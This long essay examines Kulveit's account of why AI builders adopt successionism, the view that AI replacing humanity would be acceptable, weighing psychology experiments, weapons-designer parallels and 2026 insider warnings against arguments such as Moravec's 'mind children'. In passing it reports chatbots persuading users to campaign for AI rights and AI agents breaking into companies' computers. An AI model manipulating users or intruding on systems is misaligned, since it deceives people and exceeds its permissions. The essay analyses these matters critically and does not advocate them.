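So a view held by 2 per cent of researchers can spread to more than 20 per cent within a decade. The early gains are small. Among 1,000 researchers, the view gains a net six people in the first year, and after five years its share is still only 7 per cent.

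Those six might have adopted successionism because they were miserable about their jobs and it made them feel better, or because they read a good argument for it and couldn't find the flaw. Perhaps three did one and three did the other. The equation has a single growth factor, 1.3, which is the same however we divide the credit. If relief and argument each multiplied the ratio by 1.14 a year, the combined factor would also be 1.3, so the resulting curve can't show how much each contributed.

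The real history also fits both explanations. More people talk about successionism now than in 2023, and AI has become much more capable since then. Kulveit would expect this because the tension should rise as AGI approaches. A successionist would expect it too, because arguments about superior machines are easier to take seriously as machines improve.

### Does the account assume that successionism is false?

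One commenter on Kulveit's essay suspected that most successionists reached their view largely by thinking about value, consciousness and the long-run future. He found it natural that someone who considers successionism false and dangerous would explain it in terms of memes and psychological comfort.

Kulveit's reply was that he doesn't believe good arguments account for much of the spread. Ethics and forecasting the distant future are so hard, he said, that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. Without some training in philosophy they will tend to adopt whatever theory of value fits beliefs they already hold for other reasons. He added that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind, and that those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes. (Derek Shiller's duty to replace ourselves shows that the number of philosophers who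 defend some form of the view is not quite zero.)

This reply is partly a concession, because Kulveit's explanation does depend on a judgement about the arguments. He thinks they are too weak to explain the spread of successionist views, so comfort must explain it. Someone who found the arguments strong would have less need of his explanation. The reply also applies to arguments for humanity, since people can make those too if the subject is so difficult that they can argue for anything.

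But this is not a good reason to dismiss the account, because whether researchers become successionists to feel better about their work is a factual question.

The account also can't refute successionism, because inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. But it can make a believer's confidence weaker evidence for the belief. If a driver believes a bridge is safe because he can't face a forty-mile detour, his confidence is no evidence that the bridge is safe, and we should check the inspection report instead.

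A careful version of the debunking argument goes like this:

1. Many people accept successionism because it relieves the discomfort of building AI.
2. Whether it relieves their discomfort has nothing to do with whether it's true.
3. So the fact that these people accept it is little or no evidence that it's true.

This argument seems valid, and its conclusion is useful. If forty researchers at AI companies told you that replacing humans with AI would be fine, you might be impressed, since they know a lot about AI. But if Kulveit is right about them, their agreement is weak evidence, because they have a motive to believe it whether or not it is true. You would still have to look at their arguments. The first premise is the weak point, because Kulveit gives no data for it. His evidence is a plausible mechanism, quotations from successionists that fit it, and his own familiarity with the people.

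The commenter also worried that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring could undermine nearly all of them, not just successionism. Another participant gave an answer that seems right. Comfort can't explain everything we believe, since we need accurate beliefs to do things like cross the road, but it may still explain particular beliefs that don't harm the believer if they are wrong. Views about what should happen to the universe after we are gone are a good candidate.

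### Turning the argument around

Attachment to humanity has causes too. Natural selection favoured creatures who cared about their offspring, and people don't come to love their children by reasoning. Kulveit appeals to this attachment in some of his own arguments for humanity, as when he says that most people want their children to inherit the future.

Alarm about AI may also be more comfortable than it looks. Commenters mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of its appeal is the feeling of having a secret insight into something enormously important. One commenter wondered whether he took comfort in his own alarm, since more bad news hardly hurts if you already think we are almost certainly doomed. And if you try to help and fail, the failure probably made no difference, which he described as kind of a relief.

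Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, commented that he thought one could write an essay very similar to Kulveit's about the AI safety movement. Kulveit largely agreed. He said he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the "doom memeplex" and a pile of notes about it, and that Ngo's comment gave him some motivation to write them up.

Kulveit's three requirements hold up better against this objection than a bare claim that people believe what suits them. A safety researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can see himself as a hero, and may feel that history will vindicate him. But his belief doesn't offer him a good future, and it doesn't help with the builder's dilemma, because an engineer who adopted it would feel much worse about building AI. So the account predicts that builders will be drawn to successionism and away from alarm, even if people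 in both camps need to feel like heroes.

One can also defend attachment to humanity by pointing out that nearly everyone has it, including most people who build AI, whereas the discomfort Kulveit describes falls mainly on people with a stake in the technology. We usually trust a judgement less when it suits the person making it. A court, for example, will dismiss a juror who owns shares in the defendant's company. But everyone has a stake in whether humanity continues, so nobody can judge that question neutrally.

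A better defence of attachment to humanity is that it needn't be a belief that evidence could support or undermine. A woman who wants her grandchildren to live isn't making an error, and an evolutionary explanation of the wish doesn't show that she should give it up. Successionists can answer that people once felt just as strongly about their own tribe and were right to give up some of that attachment when others argued against it. This disagreement is about ethics, and explaining where people's feelings came from won't settle it.

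The most serious objection to Kulveit's account came from a commenter who agreed with most of the essay but thought Kulveit was assuming that other people's minds work like his. The commenter suspected that most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness the essay describes, because their faith in progress stopped them from seriously considering that AI could go badly. If so, faith in progress prevents the tension that Kulveit thinks it creates by clashing with the argument for AI risk.

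If the commenter is right, there was never any discomfort for successionism to relieve. To judge who is right, we would need to know how successionists felt before they adopted the view, because they would be cheerful now on either account.

### Ammunition and antibodies

Ngo also worried about the essay's effect on the debate. He thought one could see it as the AI safety movement developing a new weapon: explaining why its opponents' views spread instead of answering them. Each side had been psychologising the other for years, but he considered this approach far more sophisticated than calling pessimists neurotic. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one on how such sets of ideas work, one arguing against successionism, and only then one on why it spreads.

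Kulveit replied that when he explains the abstract theory without an example, readers don't see its point. He also said that explaining the memetics of an ideology tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". He meant this as a defence, since any example he chose would have annoyed somebody. But it is also a good reason to share Ngo's worry, because a method that weakens true and false views alike favours whoever uses it most, and successionists can use it too.

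In the comments on Kulveit's essay, one reader spent an hour turning its arguments for humanity into slogans, including "AI Now is too soon" and "Love your neighbor, not computers", then said he felt kind of bad about manufacturing ammunition. Another reader asked what was wrong with that, since surviving meant winning, winning meant fighting, and fighting required good ammunition. A third warned that catchy slogans can polarise people.

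Kulveit hoped that knowing about the process might act as a weak antibody, because people who know they are under pressure to accept a comforting story may be more careful when they meet one. He advises readers to stop and reflect whenever they find a surprisingly elegant way out of the tension, particularly if it casts them as enlightened or heroic.

This is sensible advice, and "weak" is the right word for the warning sign because it isn't specific to successionism. Someone who has just decided to devote their life to saving the world from AI should also stop and reflect. The warning sign is also easier to apply to other people than to oneself. Readers who already dislike successionism will have a new reason to think its supporters are fooling themselves, and may never check their own views. Nobody seems to have tested whether the essay has made anyone less likely to become a successionist.

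He also suggests reducing the discomfort, so that people have less need of a story. Some of his advice is what a friend might offer, such as going outside and letting yourself feel bad for a while. The more original suggestion comes from *Ethical Design Patterns*, an essay by Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. She describes "bridging" heuristics, which are rules for what to do when two good rules conflict. In Judaism, for example, the duty to save a life overrides the Sabbath, and people who care about both can agree on when one gives way to the other. Salamon also gives the example of the designated driver. Before the term caught on, someone who opposed drunk driving had no easy answer to a friend who asked how else to get home.

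Kulveit doesn't say what the equivalent for AI would be. It might be a widely accepted rule about when engineers should refuse to work on a more powerful system, so that they could believe in both progress and caution without having to choose between them every day. If people trusted such a rule, engineers would have less reason to adopt successionism.

Kulveit's last proposal is better arguments for humanity. He warns against relying on the claim that AI will never be very capable, which he expects to look worse every year, or on a flat denial that AI systems could ever matter morally. His own list includes these points:

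- People can still become much wiser, individually and together. If a wiser humanity later decided to hand over to AI, that would be very different from drifting into it now.
- Successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, and then proceed as if they had shown that the succession we are likely to get is good.
- An AI that is good at persuading people needn't know anything about ethics. Some chatbots have already talked users into campaigning for AI rights.
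- Most people haven't agreed to be replaced, so doing it would take force or trickery.

A commenter reasonably objected that the point about wisdom conceded too much, because many successionists would happily agree that the handover should come later. He also doubted that it captured what people care about. Even if someone proved that humans had become as intelligent as they ever could, most of us wouldn't want our descendants to dwindle away while the machines prospered.

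### What would count against it

Another commenter, blunter than Ngo, thought people had always claimed that ideas they disliked were spreading because their enemies found them convenient. He thought the word "memetics" just made this claim sound scientific, without anyone doing work that might prove it wrong.

Part of the account deserves this criticism. Kulveit can say that successionism resolved the tension best if it takes over the AI industry, and that some other justification did if it fades away. The claim that strong enough tension will always produce some story to relieve it is compatible with almost any outcome, and successionism could be called "less common" whether its share was 1 per cent or 10.

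The claim about closeness is much easier to test. If it is true, people who work on making AI more capable should be more likely to be successionists than people who know just as much about AI but have less to do with building it. Suppose the invented growth factor of 1.3 from above applies only to the builders, and the factor for well-informed outsiders is 1.02. After ten years, 22 per cent of the builders would hold the view, compared with 2.4 per cent of the outsiders. If both groups instead reached 22 per cent, the arguments for successionism would start to look more important to its spread.

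One successionist in the comments said that he didn't work in AI and so lacked the temptations Kulveit describes. He argued that humanity will probably find some way to destroy itself with or without AI, and that a powerful AI could at least protect itself, so something intelligent would survive. A single case proves little, and he may have been consoling himself about a future he dreads. But if successionists outside AI were as common as successionist engineers, the builder's dilemma would be a poor explanation for the view.

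Even if successionist views were much more common among people who build AI than among outsiders, that wouldn't be enough to confirm Kulveit's account, because the belief may have led people to the job. Hans Moravec was calling intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, long before any company was close to building one, and a student who loved that idea might have gone into AI because of it. If Kulveit is right, many successionists should have joined the industry with ordinary views, become uneasy, and only then adopted successionist ones. Those who later left for other work should find the belief easier to give up.

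If Kulveit is right, successionism should also be most popular among builders who take the danger of AI seriously and can't find another excuse for building it. Builders who have always thought AI is harmless have less tension to relieve, so if successionism were just as popular among them, that would be evidence against Kulveit's account.

Finally, researchers could look at what happens when a successionist gives up his stated reason for the view. Suppose he says that AI should replace us because it will be conscious, and someone persuades him that it won't be. He should become less keen on replacement if that argument was what convinced him, but he will probably soon find another reason if he needs the belief to feel comfortable doing his job.

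## Evidence that people rationalise their work and what seems inevitable

Kulveit's explanation depends on the claim that people who do something they have doubts about, or see something unwelcome coming, tend to end up liking it more. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim for almost seventy years. The effects are real but usually modest, and the best-known explanation for them did badly in its largest test.

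None of the experiments below involved people who build AI. Most participants were students, who changed their minds about things like dull tasks and tuition fees.

### Lying for a dollar

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes an experiment in which 71 male students at Stanford did boring tasks. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant couldn't come in, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. The next participant was really an undergraduate he had hired. A control group didn't have to lie.

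An interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in then asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group and −0.05 in the $20 group, which was not a significant difference. The average in the $1 group was +1.35.

Dissonance theory explains this with the formula D / (D + C) from the previous section. Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959 and a good reason to tell a small lie, so it added much to C, while one dollar added very little. The students who lied for a dollar could still bring their opinions into line with their behaviour by deciding that turning pegs was quite interesting.

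On the way to the interview, the experimenter also told every student that most people found the tasks quite interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith say they included this remark to help anyone who wanted to persuade himself of this. The students therefore didn't have to invent a comforting story, and Kulveit thinks the same is true around AI companies.

This is thin evidence by modern standards. The analysis covered 20 students in each group, and the difference between the two paid groups was significant only at the 0.03 level. Festinger and Carlsmith also left out 7 of the 27 students in the $1 group and 4 of the 24 in the $20 group. Some had guessed the purpose of the experiment, but three had refused the money, two had told the woman that the tasks were boring, and one had demanded her phone number so that he could explain everything later. The students who resisted were probably among the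 least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out may have made the effect look bigger.

The result also counts against the popular cynical view that AI researchers believe whatever they are paid to believe, since the better-paid students changed their minds less. An engineer with an enormous salary has an obvious reason to do his job, so he should need successionism less than a colleague who does similar work for much less. One could reply that no salary can justify risking everyone's life in the way that $20 can justify a small lie about a peg-turning task. That may be true, but the Stanford students didn't have to justify anything nearly so bad, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they have to.

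### The 2024 replication

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. If your professor orders you to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, you have an excuse for writing it, but if you could have refused, you don't, and your opinion should move further towards what you wrote. This version is more relevant to AI, because nobody forces engineers to work at AI companies and most of them could easily find other jobs.

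Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this idea in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. Their 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis used 3,822 of them. Nearly all the laboratories asked about a rise in tuition fees, though one in Iran asked about classes at 6 a.m.

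One group of students was reminded that they were free to refuse, then wrote arguments for the unpopular policy. A second group was just told to write them. A third, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies. The students rated their support for the unpopular policy from 1 to 9, and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

| Group | Support afterwards | Change since the earlier rating | Felt uncomfortable | Felt conflicted |
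|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, simply instructed | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded they could refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it made no difference to their opinions. Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In an earlier review of experiments of this kind, the average effect was 0.81. Vaidis and colleagues found an effect of −0.03 when they compared the first two groups.

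Students who argued for the fee rise ended up about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). This is some support for the idea that acting against your opinion can change it. But the students who argued for the rise were still firmly against it, with an average rating of 2.60 out of 9.

The discomfort results are a bigger problem for Kulveit, because in his account people adopt successionism to feel better. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others. But among students who had been reminded they could refuse, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, and discomfort did not explain the effect of writing the essay. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about these findings because they didn't design the study to test the role of discomfort, and psychologists disagree about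 what pattern to expect. For instance, people who have already changed their minds may no longer feel uncomfortable when asked.

Another possibility is that the students talked themselves into it. If you spend ten minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, you may come up with one you find convincing, whether or not you feel bad. Festinger and Carlsmith cite earlier experiments in which people who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with changed their minds more than people who read out a prepared one.

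An AI engineer could become a successionist in the same way. Whenever he visits his parents, they ask him whether the machines are going to take over, and over the years he gets better at explaining why that wouldn't be so terrible. The prospect may never have troubled him. If this is how it usually happens, we should find successionists mainly among people who often have to defend AI, such as founders, whether or not it ever troubled them. If Kulveit is right, we should find them among people who were troubled.

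### What the replication didn't settle

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) say in *When Replication Fails* that their study didn't disprove dissonance theory, because it tested one method and others may work better.

Some critics argued that the study hadn't tested even that method properly. Students who simply received the instruction still felt moderately free, perhaps because modern consent forms tell people they can leave. If so, they may have felt dissonance too, which would explain why both groups' attitudes changed by the same amount. Sleegers and colleagues reply that in nine earlier studies the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer, and researchers still counted those studies as support for the theory.

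Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer also favoured it more. But this could have happened without dissonance, since a student who is furious about fees might feel trapped by the task and also keep their original view.

The earlier research is also weak. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred studies that used this method, and many had only ten or twenty people in each group. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which would have made it harder for them to pick whichever analysis happened to work. Sleegers and colleagues also warn that the theory risks becoming impossible to refute, because people can reduce dissonance in so many ways. Someone who doesn't change his mind may have decided that the matter is trivial, or blamed his discomfort on something else. Kulveit's account risks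 being impossible to refute for the same reason.

### Flying saucers and conscripts

The most famous evidence for dissonance theory comes from a field study. In 1954 Dorothy Martin told her followers that a great flood was coming and that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger and two colleagues planted observers in her group. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, the believers became more convinced and started looking for converts.

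Thomas Kelly, an independent researcher, disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. Drawing on recently unsealed papers, he says that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. Bunk's *It's One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever* describes evidence from the archive that the researchers interfered with the group. Henry Riecken, a co-author of *When Prophecy Fails*, rose quickly in the group and became known as "Brother Henry", and Kelly argues that he used his position to influence what happened that December. It is hard to learn how believers cope with disappointment from a group in which one of the researchers was a leading member.

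Some people think Kelly's paper is too narrow to overturn the book completely, according to a news report quoted by the blog SocraticGadfly (2025). Still, the story now seems to be poor evidence that people cling to beliefs they have a lot invested in, because in Kelly's account the people involved gave theirs up and went home.

A preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, extends this criticism by reviewing studies of military conscription and American fraternities. The studies found that serving did not lead conscripts to justify what they had gone through, and that harsher fraternity initiations did not produce more solidarity. Conscripts aren't much like AI engineers, since they can say they were forced to serve. Fraternity members are a better comparison because they chose to join. These cases suggest that people can go through something difficult or unpleasant without deciding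 that it was good.

### What evidence allows

People can also reason their way to a conclusion they want without feeling the discomfort Festinger described. The standard account of this is Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion look for reasons that would persuade an impartial observer, and adopt the conclusion only if they can find enough of them. Their wishes affect which memories they search and which arguments they check.

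This limit is looser for some beliefs than for others. A man who wants to think he is a good driver can remember the times he braked promptly, but the belief becomes hard to keep after his third crash. An AI engineer who wants to think his work is harmless faces a similar problem when AI agents start breaking into other companies' computers, as some did in 2026. Someone who believes that a universe of machines would be better than one with humans in it still needs arguments that sound good to him, but nothing he sees at work is likely to refute them.

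If Kunda is right, evidence of danger should make "it will be fine" harder to believe but have little effect on belief in successionism. Some engineers might then move from the first view to the second. However, an engineer who wants to believe in successionism also has to find a case for it that he thinks would convince somebody with no stake in AI, and many presumably decide that the case for it would not.

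### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

People also adjust to events they did nothing to cause. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and the Stanford campus in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from a panel of experts, which predicted a clear or narrow win for Al Gore, a tie, or a narrow or clear win for George W. Bush. They then rated how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

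Republicans who read that Gore was likely to win disliked the idea of a Gore presidency less, and also liked Bush less. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose, but the evidence that they liked Bush more fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People without a party showed no clear change.

People could also tell from the forecast which candidate was more popular, so some may have been following the crowd. Kay and colleagues avoided this in a second study, with 203 Stanford students. They told each student that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that the university would make a very large or very small change to tuition fees, up or down. Students disliked a large increase less when it was more likely, and were less attracted to a large cut when it was less likely. Their opinions of small changes didn't depend on the odds.

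These effects were also small compared with the effects of people's existing preferences. The published test results for the election study imply that the forecast accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush, and party for about 42 per cent (partial eta squared).

If Kay and colleagues' result applies to AI, a researcher who is sure that machines will take over no matter what he does might come to like the idea, just as Republicans came to like Gore a little more. The effect doesn't depend on people being responsible for the outcome, so it could also explain successionists who have never built AI. But it wouldn't by itself explain why builders in particular would be drawn to the view.

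The effect may also stop working when an outcome is bad enough. A disappointed Republican could tell himself that Gore would be gone in four years. Kay and colleagues mention a rival theory that people dread bad events more as those events become more likely, and some AI safety researchers do react this way. The studies don't show which reaction is stronger when the bad event is human extinction.

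### After the change arrives

The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes three field studies by the psychologist Kristin Laurin on how people react when something they have been expecting becomes real. In one, San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect liked it more than those surveyed just before. The study was tiny, with 29 people surveyed before the ban and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The two groups were also different people, so the second may have liked the ban more all along.

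In the second study, smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in places such as restaurant patios. After a law banned smoking in those places, they gave lower estimates of how much they used to smoke there, which made the ban seem like a smaller loss.

The third study had the strongest design. Laurin registered her plan in advance and surveyed the same Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. They became more positive about his presidency once it had begun, even if they had wanted somebody else to win or thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

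Laurin's earlier work suggests that people rationalise what they feel stuck with. How much their views shift also depends on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed opinion less.

Laurin's finding is more relevant to a gradual handover to AI than to human extinction, which would leave nobody to survey afterwards. For example, a government might let AI systems set interest rates one year and run the courts a few years later. If people react as Laurin's participants did, they will object to each change beforehand and mind it a bit less once it has happened. After enough of these changes, a future run by machines might seem normal to people who would have been horrified by it at the start, though they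 still wouldn't necessarily think that humans should die out.

Feeling stuck may also influence AI researchers' views. Someone who thinks AI will replace us no matter what has a reason to make peace with it, whereas thinking a treaty could prevent it would give them a reason to be angry. If Laurin is right, successionists should be rarer among people who think AI can still be stopped, even compared with colleagues who agree with them about how dangerous it is.

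### The people who built hydrogen bombs

Like engineers at AI companies, the scientists who design nuclear weapons work on something that might end civilisation. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had once campaigned against nuclear weapons, spent time in the 1980s among weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and described them in his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

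Weapons scientists knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Gusterson found that they generally believed the weapons prevented war, and that designing them was therefore decent and even moral. Working for years beside people who thought the same helped make this belief feel like common sense.

Whether people see the scientists' appeal to deterrence as a rationalisation or a sound argument depends on whether they think deterrence is a mistake. Either way, the argument depends on nuclear war being terrible, because people must fear a threat for it to deter them. So the scientists could justify their work without changing their opinion of the disaster it might cause.

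The closest equivalent at an AI company is the belief that it is better for a careful firm to develop advanced AI first. This belief also lets people keep thinking that an AI disaster would be terrible. If Livermore is a good guide, most engineers who are troubled by their work will adopt a belief like this, and few will become successionists.

Livermore may not be a good guide, because nobody could take comfort in the thought of nuclear weapons outlasting humanity. AI can at least be imagined as a successor with thoughts and projects of its own. The comparison suggests that discomfort about dangerous work isn't enough to produce successionism, and that people also need some way to see the dangerous thing as valuable.

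### Warnings from inside the companies

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and published a warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

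Two colleagues who were still at the company backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

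In July, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for tools to slow down the automated development of AI. More than 1,300 employees signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that builders cope mainly by denying the danger. If they did, the people with the most invested in AI should be the calmest. Senior staff usually have more money, reputation and years of work at stake than new recruits, yet Marks says they worry more.

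Marks's remark is an impression, not a survey finding. Senior people may worry more because they see unreleased models, or because those who took AI seriously early on have had longer to be promoted. Marks and Hubinger also work on safety at the company that talks most about safety, so their colleagues may be unusually worried. Nolan reports Coxon's view that OpenAI staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake. If Coxon is right, some people building AI cope by not thinking very hard about the danger.

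The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. That doesn't fit well with some people's suspicion that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors. The suspicion is harder to rule out for people who stayed, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But more than a thousand people at competing companies would be a lot to recruit into a marketing campaign, particularly one that asks for their own work to be slowed down.

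### Warning and building at the same time

Coxon resolved the conflict between his beliefs and his job by quitting. Most people who share his fears have stayed, and dissonance theory ought to explain their case.

Warning the public may make it easier for someone to stay in their job. The imaginary engineer from the previous section had reasons against his job worth 6 points and reasons in favour worth 4, so his dissonance was 6/10, or 0.6. Suppose he signs a letter asking for restraint, and being able to think of himself as one of the honest ones adds 2 points in favour. His dissonance falls to 6/12, or 0.5. If he also thinks that rivals would be more reckless, which was worth 5 points, it falls to 6/17, or about 0.35. Although he still thinks the risk is large, he has most of the comfort he would get from believing it was small.

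But the warning could just as easily make him feel worse. Once he has told his friends that his work might kill them, he will find the danger harder to ignore at work. If the reasons against the job rise from 6 points to 12, his dissonance is 12/23, or about 0.52. The theory doesn't predict whether the warning will make him feel better or worse, so it does little to explain why people warn and stay.

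People who think the AI race is inevitable may be right. If five companies are racing and one stops, the other four will carry on. A researcher at any of them could reasonably want all five to slow down and still think it pointless to leave on his own. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes lab leaders asking governments and rivals for restraint that the leaders don't think they can safely exercise alone.

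Coxon thinks this reasoning has become an excuse. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The same thought made Republicans a little fonder of Gore, but the researchers Coxon was addressing mostly used it to justify staying in their jobs rather than to welcome the result.

If governments passed a binding rule that slowed every company equally, it would be easier to tell whether rivals were people's real reason for staying or an excuse. Those who sincerely stayed because of rivals should welcome the rule. If they immediately found another reason to continue at full speed, we might suspect that rivals had never been the real reason. Companies' behaviour already gives some grounds for suspicion. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who complained that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and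 pointed to OpenAI's efforts against compulsory audits. But that is evidence about the company, and an engineer who signed the letter may also have objected to the lobbying.

All this is consistent with Kulveit's view, since he thinks other justifications are more common than successionism. Still, successionism should be most useful to people like these, who take the danger seriously and mostly go on building AI. Those who spoke up in September described extinction as a catastrophe. Successionists may have kept quiet, or could have signed the letter to get more time to build a worthy successor. But the letter shows that people who build AI can fear it, keep their jobs and ask for its development to be slowed down without coming to like the idea of being replaced.

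### From tuition fees to extinction

Coming to believe that humanity should make way for machines is a much bigger change than forming a slightly milder opinion of tuition fees. The students in the 2024 replication gave their opinions right after writing one short essay, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. An engineer may spend ten years at an AI company, and the experiments were too short to show whether small changes add up over that time or soon fade.

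The stakes are also higher for extinction than for student fees. Kay and colleagues found that people rationalise more when they care about the outcome, so the effect might be larger for extinction. But an engineer with a daughter also has much stronger reasons to resist rationalising it than a student has to resist rationalising fees.

Even so, a small average effect can nearly double the number of people who hold a rare belief. Suppose that people's attitudes to being replaced by AI follow a bell curve, and that the most favourable 2 per cent find it acceptable. If working in AI moved everyone's attitude by as much as the essay moved the students, a d of 0.26, that share would rise to about 3.6 per cent. Nearly half the successionists in AI would then hold their view because of their work, while more than 96 per cent of people in the field would still reject it.

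This calculation depends heavily on the invented 2 per cent and the bell curve, and the real effect of building AI could be much larger than 0.26, or zero. The result also wouldn't show that discomfort was responsible, because the students may simply have persuaded themselves. But the calculation suggests that the experiments could support an influence large enough to convert someone already close to successionism, though not someone who finds the idea repulsive. It doesn't explain how the first person came to be close.

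## The ideas that make replacement sound good

Some people come close to successionism just by hearing arguments for it that they can't easily answer. Most of these arguments are older than today's AI companies and start from common beliefs, such as that parents should let their children go or that prejudice is wrong. When the arguments are wrong, the error is usually in the step from how the world is to what we should do.

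### Machines as our children

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec argued that we inherit both genes and culture from our ancestors. Culture includes everything from languages to bridge design, and it has always needed humans to keep it going. Moravec expected intelligent machines to take over this job. Our DNA would then be "out of a job", he wrote in a passage excerpted on organism.earth, because culture could carry on without it.

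In another passage he predicts that our "artificial progeny" will usurp the human race. This didn't worry him much. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that he considers the machines "ourselves in more potent form". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Good parents are glad when their children outdo them, and they leave them what they own.
2. Intelligent machines will be our children in the way that matters, because we made them and they will carry on our culture.
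3. So we should be glad to leave them the world.

Someone who has spent years teaching a robot to cross a room may well feel like its parent. Thinking of AI as a child also makes replacement easier to accept, because people would rather be replaced by their own children than by strangers.

Richard Sutton uses the same comparison. According to Landymore, he asked whether you would want a button that turned your child off whenever it did the wrong thing. But he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they aren't us and be horrified. This greatly weakens the argument, because if we can choose either description, the second premise isn't a fact about machines, and someone who chooses the other description has made no mistake.

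Patel objected that kinship alone gives us little reason to welcome our successors, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation was going to be Nazis. He added that parents try to give their children decent values before the children are in charge of anything. Sutton replied by asking whether there are any values everyone can agree on, and said that any change should be voluntary. But parents raise honest children without first agreeing on a theory of ethics, so the lack of universal values doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle.

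Another problem with the comparison is that people already have children. If a couple adopts a second child, the first expects to share the house with him, not to move out. So even if machines were our offspring, that would only be a reason to make room for them, and a successionist would still have to explain why the human children should get nothing.

Moravec's plans for his mind children were surprisingly strict. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he imagined that by about 2050 robots would do all the work, humans would live on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies, and only humans would vote. He saw few reasons for qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Anyone who wanted to become a powerful machine would have to give up their legal standing as a human, take a severance payment and leave Earth.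 In space, these beings would compete and sometimes eat one another.

The humans in Moravec's story keep the planet and most of the legal power for as long as they can, rather than letting their machine children inherit them. He doesn't give a reason to think they would, or should, keep them forever, and the abstract of the same talk includes the phrase "worthy successor", years before Daniel Faggella made it a slogan.

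The family metaphor can also lead people to see digital minds as an alternative to having children. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party at which the host told a room of AI workers how amazing it was to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. Spinney's account relies on a guest's paraphrase. The host also hoped to live on himself, which makes him a transhumanist but not necessarily a successionist.

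### The widening moral circle

Over the past few centuries many people have come to think that they were wrong to care less about others because of their race or sex, and some now say the same about species. Larry Page extended this thought to machines when he called Elon Musk a speciesist. The argument has these steps:

1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight because of what it is made of.
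2. Some future AIs will have interests, and perhaps much richer ones than ours.
3. So it is wrong to insist that humans must keep the world.

Technologists are used to running the same program on different hardware, so they may find the first premise more obvious than most people do. Kulveit points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that many Westerners also grew up with civil rights activists as their heroes. Someone who defends machines can feel he is on the same side as those activists.

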